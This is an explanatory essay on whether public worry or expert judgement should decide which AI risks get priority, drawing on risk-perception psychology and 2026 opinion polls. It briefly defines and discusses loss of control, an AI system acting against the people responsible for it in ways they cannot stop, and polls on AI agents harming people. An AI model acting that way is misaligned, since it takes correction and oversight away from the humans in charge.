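# Should public concern decide which AI risks get priority?

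## What it would mean for public concern to set AI priorities

Artificial intelligence could harm people in many ways, and nobody has the money or staff to work on all of them at once. Governments, AI companies and research funders therefore choose which risks to address first. They could follow public concern, which pollsters measure by asking people which AI risks worry them and ranking the risks accordingly. They could also follow the judgement of specialists, whose ranking often differs from the public's. People had the same dispute over nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and most of the vocabulary comes from those debates. Much of the confusion comes from using one word for several things, so this section begins by defining the terms.

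### Risk, concern and priority

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad might happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. The standard meaning in many disciplines is now the probability of an event multiplied by some measure of how bad it would be. This meaning entered risk analysis through a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

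Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital network has a 10% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The milder outcome contributes one expected death and the worse one contributes ten, so the expected harm is eleven deaths, nearly all from the very unlikely outcome.

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC, 2017), which advises regulators and policy makers, defines risk more broadly as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity or event, and about their severity, for something that humans value. Somebody therefore has to say what humans value before anybody can multiply probability by severity. Deaths are easy to count, but the loss of a trade that took twenty years to learn is harder to quantify, and two careful analysts may score it quite differently.

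Concern is how much a risk worries a person. She may worry because a harm is likely or severe, but also because it would fall on the wrong people or because she distrusts whoever is in charge. Psychologists in the 1970s often treated concern as a rough guess at expected harm, but later research made that view hard to defend. People's sense of how serious a danger is depends heavily on things that the standard measures leave out, such as whether anyone controls it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this sense is closer to an attitude than to an estimate. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found only a weak correlation between how much people worried about a risk and how large they judged it to be, even for the same hazard.

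Suppose a bookkeeper named Marta worries more about AI taking her job than about anything else it might do, because she has a mortgage to pay. But she thinks a cyberattack that shuts her bank for a week is more likely in the next five years, since her employer seems too disorganised to replace her soon. And if she could choose one AI risk for the government to act on first, she would choose loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot stop or correct. She reasons that she could retrain and that the bank has its own security staff, but she can't think of anyone whose job is to deal with such a system.

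Marta is most concerned about job loss, thinks the cyberattack is most likely, and would give priority to loss of control. These views are consistent. A priority is a claim on the next unit of money, staff or legislative time, which is different from the size of a risk. If a pollster recorded only her concern, a minister who read it as her priority would wrongly conclude that she wanted job loss addressed first.

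Real people may be less divided than Marta. In *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) asked 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts separate questions about worry, probability and the need for personal and government action. Worry largely explained why some respondents wanted more action than others. It also explained much of why the same respondent wanted more action on some risks than on others, though people also wanted more done about risks they thought more probable. Worry in turn depended a good deal on perceived probability. This is hard to square with Sjöberg's weak correlation, perhaps because judging "risk" is different from judging probability. Worry looks like a fair proxy for wanting action, but it fails in cases like Marta's.

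Salience, by contrast, is how readily an issue comes to mind when people say, unprompted, what matters. If a pollster asked Marta to name the most important problem facing the country, she would probably say prices and not mention AI. The Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports on 10,492 people who have answered that question in their own words since 2023. The economy and inflation came top across party lines. We can't tell from such a result how worried the same people would be about AI if they saw it on a list.

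Part of the trouble is that "most important problem" combines an issue's importance with the degree to which it is currently a problem. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the two and treats the "important problem" as their product. Suppose Marta gives national security an importance of 0.5 and prices an importance of 0.2, but security is going well (0.1 on the problem scale) and prices are going badly (0.8). Security scores 0.05 and prices score 0.16, so she names prices as the most important problem, although she cares more about security. A harm that lies mostly in the future will tend to score low on the problem scale, however much people care about it.

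The wording of a survey question can change which problem the public ranks first. In September 2009 Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of the question. When asked the traditional version, about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. Another version asked which problem would be the most serious for the world in the future if nobody acted to stop it. In that group, 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named any other problem, and only 10% named the economy. A telephone survey two months later found much the same pattern. A poll percentage is therefore weak evidence of whether the public cares about a future AI risk unless the question's wording is known.

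Surveys combine Marta's answers with everyone else's. A concern distribution is the spread of answers across a population when people say how much each of several risks worries them. A concern ranking orders the risks by applying a counting rule to that distribution, and the choice of rule can change which risk comes first. Suppose 100 people score two risks from 0 to 10. Sixty of them give job loss a 6 and loss of control a 5, and the other forty give job loss a 2 and loss of control a 9. If we count each person's top worry, job loss ranks first by 60 to 40. If we average the same scores, loss of control ranks first by 6.6 to 4.4.

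Experts have concerns too, and these can differ from their own assessments of risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, a survey in several anonymous rounds where participants see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. One part was an expert assessment, a structured judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For each risk in their field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Separately, they picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks by concern but twentieth by severity. Some of that gap may be an artefact of the method, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could pick any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues also say the experts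 may have been considering something that the severity scale missed.

### The risks, and who rations what

Six kinds of AI risk are enough to compare the public with the experts. Job loss is AI taking over paid work. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect AI to automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and report that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the old. False information is AI output that leads people to believe untrue things, whether accidentally or deliberately (some studies count deliberate cases separately, as disinformation). Misuse is using AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Overreliance is trusting AI output without enough scrutiny, or depending on it until one's own skills weaken. Concentrated power is the build-up of wealth and influence among the few who own or control the strongest systems.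 Loss of control is the risk Marta wants the government to address first.

The categories overlap, and a stolen model that helps a small group seize power would fit at least two.

Legislatures, regulators and AI companies all set priorities among these risks, but they have different resources to allocate. Legislatures allocate time, and a committee that spends weeks on fake videos has less of it for worker retraining. According to Yeager and colleagues, democratic policy-makers decide where to direct legislative attention partly by the public's concerns, which they learn about from letters, telephone calls and opinion polls. Regulators allocate inspectors and enforcement cases. AI companies allocate engineers, computing power and the delay they will accept before a release. Engineers assigned to test whether a model could help someone build a pathogen are unavailable to test how often it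 makes things up.

Research funders can't fund everything, and they often use lists drawn up by scientists to help them choose. A recent list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes separate headings for evaluating AI systems, for their downstream impact and for assessing loss-of-control risk. A funder with only one grant left still has to choose among these headings.

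The people who control these budgets are mostly not the people who stand to be hurt. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and placed the main responsibility for acting on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. This difference is a large part of why people ask whether the public's worries should bind those who control the budgets.

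### Three readings of "shape"

"Public concern should shape AI priorities" is a sentence that many people would sign. They would not all be signing the same thing.

Letting public concern set AI priorities could mean treating it as a mandate. Risks would then be funded in the order the public ranks them. If job loss ranked first, it would get the next available money, and officials would decide only how to spend it. Experts could advise on what would work against job loss but would have no say in whether another risk should come first.

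It could mean, more modestly, that concern is one factor in a calculation. Let E be a risk's share of total expected harm and C its share of total concern, and give each risk the score (1 − w)E + wC, where w ranges from 0, which ignores concern, to 1, which gives the mandate. Suppose the only two risks are cyberattacks, with 60% of the expected harm and 30% of the concern, and job loss, with 40% of the harm and 70% of the concern. Cyberattacks come first if w is below one third, and job loss comes first if it is above. The ranking therefore depends on w, which neither a survey nor a risk model can supply. The score may also count likelihood twice, since people worry partly because they think a harm is likely, and E already includes likelihood.

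It could also mean treating public concern as evidence to investigate. For example, bookkeepers may notice that firms no longer replace colleagues who leave, well before labour statistics show it. If an investigation finds that they are right, officials would raise their estimate of the expected harm from job loss, and therefore its priority. If they are wrong, its priority would stay the same. This differs from giving concern a weight of its own, which would still count towards a risk's priority even after an investigation had found nothing.

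IRGC recommends a procedure that allows for both weight and evidence. It pairs a risk assessment, which covers the measurable features of a hazard, with a concern assessment, a systematic study of what the affected people believe, value and fear. The concern assessment includes checks for bias in how people perceive the risk and for conflict over who gets the benefits and who bears the harm. Decision-makers then combine both assessments with societal values, economic interests and political considerations, so the order of people's worries alone doesn't decide the outcome. They judge the risk acceptable, tolerable if someone reduces it, or intolerable.

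IRGC's example is the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early warnings. When the warnings returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without even a temporary closure. IRGC attributes this success to combining stock science with an assessment of the concerns of fishermen and the industry, who also took part in the decision. One fishery is limited evidence, but in this case concern informed the decision without dictating it.

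So a person can reject the mandate and accept the rest. A regulator with ten inspectors and a survey that ranks job loss first could refuse to assign all ten to job loss, because another counting rule would have ranked something else first, or because respondents like Marta worry about one thing and want action on another. She can still give concern some weight, perhaps because living in fear is itself a harm, or because people who bear a risk should have a voice in how others handle it. She can also send one inspector to find out what the worried respondents have seen. A stricter colleague might agree to send that inspector but give concern no weight after the inspector reports. A defender of the mandate will object that officials who can choose how much weight to give public concern could choose to give it none.

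A case where public concern and expert judgment conflict can show which reading someone holds. Suppose a well-run survey ranks job loss above cyberattacks under every sensible counting rule, and respondents want action in that order. Specialists have examined the reasons for the worry and corrected their estimates wherever the public had noticed something they had missed, but they still find that an extra dollar would prevent more expected harm if spent on cyberattacks. Should public concern alone move that dollar to job loss? Someone who answers "always" treats concern as a mandate, someone who answers "sometimes" treats it as a weight, and someone who answers "never" treats it as evidence at most.

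## Dread, familiarity and ease of recall in lay judgements of risk

The weight a public worry deserves depends partly on its cause. If people fear a technology because they overestimate how many people it kills, publishing the correct figure should ease some of the fear, but it will do little if they fear the technology because nobody asked before exposing them to it. Psychologists began trying to distinguish such causes in the 1970s, when many Americans feared nuclear power more than cars, although cars killed far more of them.

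### From nine qualities to two dimensions

Chauncey Starr, an engineer, proposed using economic data to work out which risks a society accepts. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough?* They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns, food colouring and nuclear power. Researchers call this approach psychometric because it measures attitudes on numerical scales.

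Some participants put the 30 items in order of the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest against it, so that an item twice as risky got a 20. Others scored benefits in the same way. Everybody then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
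- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Averaging over the participants leaves nine numbers for each hazard, and many of these rise and fall together. Hazards that people take on voluntarily, for example, also tend to be ones they know well and can control. Factor analysis uses this overlap to shorten the description. The analyst rescales the nine qualities to a common spread and then finds the weighted sum

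F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

on which the hazards differ most, where the z's are a hazard's rescaled scores and the w's are the weights. The next step is to find another sum, uncorrelated with F, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. In the 1978 data, two such sums accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine qualities. A map with two axes can therefore replace the whole table of ratings at the cost of a fifth of the detail.

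The analyst names each axis after the qualities that correlate with it. In later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), one axis is dread. It combines lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, a gut feeling of dread, and an unfair split between those who benefit and those who bear the risk. The other is unfamiliarity, which researchers call "unknown risk". Hazards high on it are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm, and neither scientists nor the people exposed know them well.

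In the 1978 results, however, involuntariness and lack of control aligned with the unfamiliarity axis, and the rating of dread itself was split almost evenly between the two axes. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Lack of control now aligned firmly with the dread axis, and involuntariness aligned equally with both. So the axes are convenient summaries of one set of ratings, and their exact make-up shifts with the sample and the decade. The hazards' risk rankings were more stable, correlating at 0.83 between the two studies despite the 35-year gap and the change of population.

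In the 2013 data, the two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained about 60% of the differences in average perceived risk between hazards. As expected, people rated hazards they dreaded more as riskier. Unfamiliarity was about as strongly related to the ratings, but in the opposite direction. At a given level of dread, people rated better-known hazards as riskier. Handguns were rated riskiest, followed by nuclear power, with smoking and fire fighting close behind.

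In 1978 the newness of a hazard had almost no correlation with its perceived risk (0.05), while dread had a strong one (0.64), which fits poorly with the common belief that people fear whatever is new. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine qualities separately, newness did go with higher risk, but so did precise knowledge of the risk among the people exposed. With only 30 hazards and qualities that overlap so heavily, neither result is strong evidence, but the theory's claim about dread is better supported than its claim about unfamiliarity.

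### What experts and lay people counted

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) gave the list of 30 items to three lay groups and 15 experts who worked on risk assessment. The lay groups were 40 League members, 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club, a service organisation of business and professional people. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts thought X-rays, surgery, swimming and ordinary electric power riskier than the lay groups did, so they were not simply calmer about risk in general.

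The researchers could find technical estimates of annual American deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' risk ratings correlated with those estimates at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League members, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the Active Club. Squaring these correlations shows that annual deaths account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% in the lay groups' ratings. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the experts treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The lay groups evidently considered other factors as well.

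For nuclear power, disaster potential seemed to explain much or all of the gap between perceived risk and annual deaths. It explained much less for other hazards, because few of the others on the list can produce a disaster. The researchers measured disaster potential by asking participants how many times more deaths a hazard would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one, a figure they called the disaster multiplier. Somebody who expects 50 deaths in an average year and gives a multiplier of 1,000 expects 50,000 in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the official US assessment of 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million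 to one against it in the next year.

An accident can have a large imagined death toll but a small expected harm. One that killed 100,000 people and had a one in two million chance of happening each year would add 0.05 expected deaths a year, compared with roughly 50,000 actual deaths a year from motor vehicles. People who ranked nuclear power first must have thought a catastrophe was far more likely than the Reactor Safety Study estimated, or given it more weight than its expected deaths alone. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, which supports the first explanation. The official figure was also open to dispute, because a government review committee said it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, though it could not say by how much.

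The nine qualities explained some of the rest. Four things together predicted League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95): their estimates of deaths in a normal year, their disaster multipliers, and their ratings of dread and of the chance that a mishap would be fatal. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, took such results to mean that lay people have a richer idea of risk than most technical experts. But a sample of fifteen experts is weak evidence for any claim about experts in general.

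### Ease of recall

The lay ratings depended only partly on deaths, and people also misjudge how many deaths a risk causes. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a shortcut they called availability, in which people judge an event likely or frequent if examples come easily to mind. In one test, they asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people say first, because it is easier to search for words by their opening letter, but K is more common as the third. The shortcut usually works, since frequent things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as a recent disaster or a good film.

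In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tested this on causes of death. They told students and League members that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Barbara Combs and Slovic later counted the deaths that two newspapers reported in alternate months of one year. The table combines some of the figures from Slovic and colleagues. Its last column covers one newspaper, from Eugene, Oregon.

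| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimated deaths a year | Deaths the newspaper reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 99 | 564 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 0 |
| Stomach cancer | 95,120 | 3,283 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 12 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 88,879 | 715 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 88,838 | 111 |

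These estimates combine two errors. The first is that people guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. This accounts for much of the botulism estimate, which was about ninety times too high even though the newspaper reported no botulism deaths. The second error comes from availability, which shows up in departures from this general pattern. Participants underestimated homicide by a factor of about three but diabetes by a factor of 26, so they judged homicide the more common cause of death when diabetes killed twice as many people. They also thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. The causes people underestimated most were mostly undramatic ones that kill one person at a time and that many people survive.

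Even with actual frequency held constant, the estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths reported in each newspaper (0.89 for one and 0.85 for the other). Slovic and colleagues warn against concluding that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may also print what readers already care about. If coverage does drive estimates, a hazard can seem more likely merely because people keep discussing it, which leads to more discussion. This self-reinforcing process is called an availability cascade.

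People were also overconfident. In a follow-up, 30% of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 in favour of the false claim that homicide was more frequent than suicide.

Lay estimates of the absolute number of deaths are unreliable. People told that electrocution causes 1,000 deaths a year gave estimates as much as a factor of five lower than people told that motor accidents cause 50,000. In another study, people asked how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average answer of 393. People told that 80 million catch influenza in a normal year, and then asked how many die, gave an answer equivalent to 6 per 100,000. Anyone using lay probabilities directly to calculate expected harm would have to explain which estimate to use. Lay rankings are more reliable, because participants usually knew which causes killed the most people and which the fewest.

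Relying on ease of recall can lower concern as well as raise it. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining a flood worse than any they remembered. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade. A harm that has never happened may therefore get too little attention, unless something else, such as fiction, helps people picture it.

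Experts have the same weakness once they go beyond their data. Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each branch caused, with a last branch for "all other problems". After the researchers removed the starter, ignition and mischief branches, ordinary participants put the "other" share at 14% instead of the correct 47%, and professional mechanics put it at 22% instead of 44%. People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. A pollster may well record more total concern about false information by listing accidental and deliberate kinds separately, although no study of AI concern supports this guess.

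### Why risk and benefit move in opposite directions

The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, call this a common pattern and trace it to work by Ali Alhakami and Slovic in 1994. The pattern is odd because societies have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless, so we would expect the riskier technologies still in use to be, if anything, more beneficial.

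The usual explanation is that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power will say its benefits are high and its risks low without having examined either. If so, information about benefits alone should change the perceived risk, and it often did in experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published in 2000.

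Yet in their study of 30 hazards, Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and in the 2013 repeat the correlation was practically zero. This may be because one group of participants judged risks and another judged benefits, so no individual's liking for a technology could affect both scores. The instructions also told each group to ignore whichever of the two it was not judging. The tendency for perceived risk to fall as perceived benefit rises probably reflects how a person judges a technology she has feelings about more than how hazards compare with one another.

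If a person dislikes AI in general, her dislike should raise all her AI worries together, and if it raises them equally, their order stays the same. It would therefore distort a ranking of AI concerns much less than a comparison between AI and some other technology.

### What the averages hide

For nearly all the correlations so far, researchers averaged each hazard's ratings over all participants before they looked for a relation between dread and risk. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) point out in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* that this averaging inflates the correlations.

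The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the shared parts of people's dread and risk ratings correlate at ρ across hazards. Suppose also that each rating contains a personal part, unrelated to anything else, whose variance is v times that of the shared part. The correlation between the averages of n people is then

r = ρ / (1 + v/n).

With ρ = 0.8 and v = 4, one person's ratings of dread and risk correlate at only 0.16, so dread explains less than 3% of the variance in her risk ratings. Averaging the ratings of 75 such people raises the correlation to 0.76, and dread then explains 58% of the variance. The correlation rises because averaging cancels out most of what is particular to each person, even though no one's own ratings have changed.

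Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, goes further and argues that the standard view, in which the public reacts against technologies that are new, dreaded and run by people it distrusts, rests on a misleading method that researchers have used repeatedly. He also disputes the contrast with experts. By his account, experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. If he is right, the 15 experts of 1979 were poor evidence that training makes people indifferent to dread, and anyone using an expert ranking should check how many of the experts manage the risks they rate.

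Defenders of averaging can reasonably reply that studies which avoided it usually also changed the question, as Bronfman and colleagues note. The original research asked why people rate one hazard as riskier than another. The newer studies often asked why one person rates a given hazard as riskier than another person does. Dread might explain the first difference well and the second badly. In *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), Bronfman and colleagues tried the second question and found that factors of the familiar kind explained more about individuals than earlier work had suggested. Their factors, catastrophic potential and personal and social exposure, differed slightly from the original pair.

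The criticism most weakens claims about individuals. A concern ranking is computed from a whole population, so a relation between averages is a fair guide to where a hazard will rank. But it doesn't explain why Marta, the bookkeeper with the mortgage, worries about her job. An official who hears that "people fear this because they dread it" is hearing about an average person, who may resemble few real people.

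### Where AI risks would fall

Researchers have borrowed parts of this approach for AI. Brauner and colleagues had 1,100 Germans rate the risks and benefits of 71 statements about AI's future. For *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 Germans about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. They distinguished between systems that recognise a pattern, predict what comes next, recommend an action, or decide by themselves. In all three fields, people found systems with more autonomy more threatening. Respondents were fairly relaxed about software that identified an illness or suggested a therapy, but noticeably less so about software that chose the treatment alone. Overall, they were less worried about AI in medicine than in lending or hiring.

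This result fits the older research because taking a decision out of human hands resembles the lack of control that goes with dread. The fit is loose, since neither study used the dread and unfamiliarity scales. Kieslich and colleagues also surveyed people before most had used a chatbot. The placements in the next table are therefore inferred by applying the nine qualities, and the unfairness that later studies added to dread, to the six AI risks. A survey could prove any of them wrong.

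| AI risk | Likely dread | Likely unfamiliarity | What comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High: nobody can stop it, and it could kill many at once | High: new, and science knows it poorly | Mostly films |
| Misuse for weapons | High: involuntary, could kill many at once | Medium: old weapons, new help | Past attacks |
| Concentrated power | Medium: involuntary and unfair, seldom directly fatal | Medium: old pattern, hard to observe from outside | Famous companies and their owners |
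| Job loss | Medium: involuntary, hard to avert, seldom fatal | Low: machines have replaced workers before | Layoffs, people one knows |
| False information | Low to medium: partly avoidable, seldom fatal | Medium: old as lying, but the deceived don't notice | Fake pictures and videos |
| Overreliance | Low: mostly voluntary, harms people singly | High: slow and hard to notice | Very little |

Loss of control rates about as high on dread and unfamiliarity as nuclear power did in 1978. By 2013, nuclear power had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity, yet people still rated it the second riskiest. If loss of control followed the same path, people could get used to AI systems and still dread the ones that nobody can stop. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity and trust lowered the perceived risk of AI built for specific tasks, which is some evidence for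 the more hopeful view that familiarity reassures people. But that result concerns how well people know a technology, while the finding that better-known hazards seem riskier came from comparing different hazards, so both can be true.

Overreliance looks more like food colouring. People in 2013 thought food colouring was slow to do harm and poorly understood by those who eat it. Hardly anyone dreaded it, and it had one of the lowest risk scores on the list. The theory would predict little public concern about overreliance. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed did worry about it, though probably not out of dread.

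Job loss fits the scheme worst. The original instructions asked people to consider the risk of dying, and three of the nine qualities are about deaths: how soon they come, how many come at once and how likely a mishap is to cause them. Losing a job, being lied to by a machine and living under a few very rich firms are bad in ways those scales barely measure. A researcher could drop or reword those three questions, but the resulting dimensions might then differ from dread and unfamiliarity as the older studies measured them.

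Even so, the table supports a rough prediction about how people will respond when pollsters show them a list of AI risks. If concern depends mainly on dread, weapons and loss of control should rank near the top. If ease of recall matters more, job loss and false information should rank above them.

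## What the public ranks highest among AI risks

In 2026 polls, the AI risk that ranks highest changes with the form of the question, so the results don't show whether dread or ease of recall drives public concern. Large majorities of Americans say it is important to keep AI under human control when they rate that aim by itself. Asked to choose between loss of control and economic disruption, they tend to choose economic disruption. Asked to choose between AI agents acting alone and people using AI to do harm, just over half choose people using AI to do harm. None of the results below ranks all six risks, so readers have to piece together the public's ranking from them.

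### Which risks led in the polls

In a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government's approach to AI to keep the technology under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. The poll was run by AP-NORC, a centre operated by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives its margin of sampling error as 2.9 percentage points either way. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that most adults also gave one of those answers for limiting environmental harm and for growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

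Loss of control and job loss roughly tie for first place in that poll. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, was most concerned about people losing their jobs, including himself, and could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. On loss of control, he brought up *The Terminator*. He is only one man, but these are the images we would expect for each risk if people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind.

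Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The word "potentially" makes it easy to agree, since a person can think the threat remote and still be somewhat concerned about it. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

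CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also concerned that AI might take jobs, though optimistic about scientific advances. An earlier CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 May, covered concentrated power, a risk that pollsters seldom ask about. It asked what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to do. For both "Give themselves more power" and "Replace human workers with AI", 78% said yes, compared with 71% for scientific and medical advances. These answers are only indirect evidence of concern, because they are about the companies' motives, and a person can suspect a motive without worrying about it.

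Poll results on job loss differ greatly depending on whose jobs the question covers. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. When the same polling company, Gallup (2026), asked about the country, 79% of Americans said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. The first figure measures worry, but only about oneself, so it leaves out a parent who feels secure at work and fears for her son. The second measures a forecast, which a retired person could make without worrying. Either could appear in a headline as "concern about jobs", though they differ by 52 points.

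Two other September polls measured alarm about AI in general or about the worst outcome, and neither ranks the risks. The Economist/YouGov (2026) published tables for 1,401 registered voters from a survey on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to human control and to protecting workers. The parties seem to disagree more about how serious the danger is than about which aims matter most.

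*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), published the same week, reports that about two-thirds of poll respondents saw a moderate risk of this.

None of these figures covers false information, which should rank high if people rank risks mainly by how easily they recall them. Half of the prediction about recall is therefore untested. Overreliance is also missing from the polling, so it could not have ranked first.

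### How eight in ten people can put two aims first

The AP-NORC result makes sense if people can call an aim "highly important" without ranking it above the others. If exactly 80 of 100 people call human control highly important and 80 say the same of protecting workers, at least 60 must have said it of both, because only 20 are missing from each group. Those people's answers don't show which aim they would put first.

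Suppose 70 people call both aims highly important, 10 call neither highly important, 10 choose only control and 10 choose only workers. Only the last 20 people affect which aim ranks higher, and they split evenly. The other 80 could include two people who ticked the same boxes even though one would give up a million jobs for slightly better control and the other would do the opposite. This can happen because respondents can rate an aim highly without giving up any other aim.

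Separating "extremely" from "very" would recover some of the order, but it would also introduce a problem, because some people choose the strongest word more readily than others. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such differences in 5,255 US adults' answers to nine questions about AI risk in a Pew Research Center survey. They used latent class analysis, which assumes a population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates each group's size and pattern from the data.

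Dividing people into four groups fitted the data best. The researchers named them Concerned Pragmatists (43% of adults), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (18%) and AI Ambivalent (11%). Groups that were more worried about AI also rated dangers on the road, including speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as a sign that people apply a general outlook on danger across subjects. Part of the pattern could also come from a habit of choosing the top of any scale. Under either explanation, a high rating for loss of control or job loss partly reflects the person who gave it.

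An analyst who has each respondent's ratings can subtract that respondent's average, leaving only the differences the respondent sees between risks. Published totals don't allow this, so a newspaper reader who sees 80% beside one risk and 78% beside another has very little evidence of which the public ranks higher.

### Other ways of asking

Asking people for their single greatest worry forces them to choose, so the results spread out. But the answers don't show people's second choices or whether they nearly chose something else.

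Pollsters can also measure salience by letting people answer in their own words. In the Weidenbaum Center's open-ended surveys, the economy and inflation came top. AI ranks much higher when people are asked about the future. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The five-year horizon probably helped, since Yeager and colleagues found that asking about the future also raised global warming's ranking.

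The AI risks that people in the Public First survey most often feared were job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media does not rank the three, but it notes that many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. The guess that loss of control is mostly a film plot may therefore understate public concern, though films may also explain why so many people mention it.

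In the same survey, the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. Worry about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level workers was especially strong in the richer countries. Most of the evidence here comes from polls in the United States, one of the two most pessimistic of the fifteen countries, so job losses might not rank so high worldwide.

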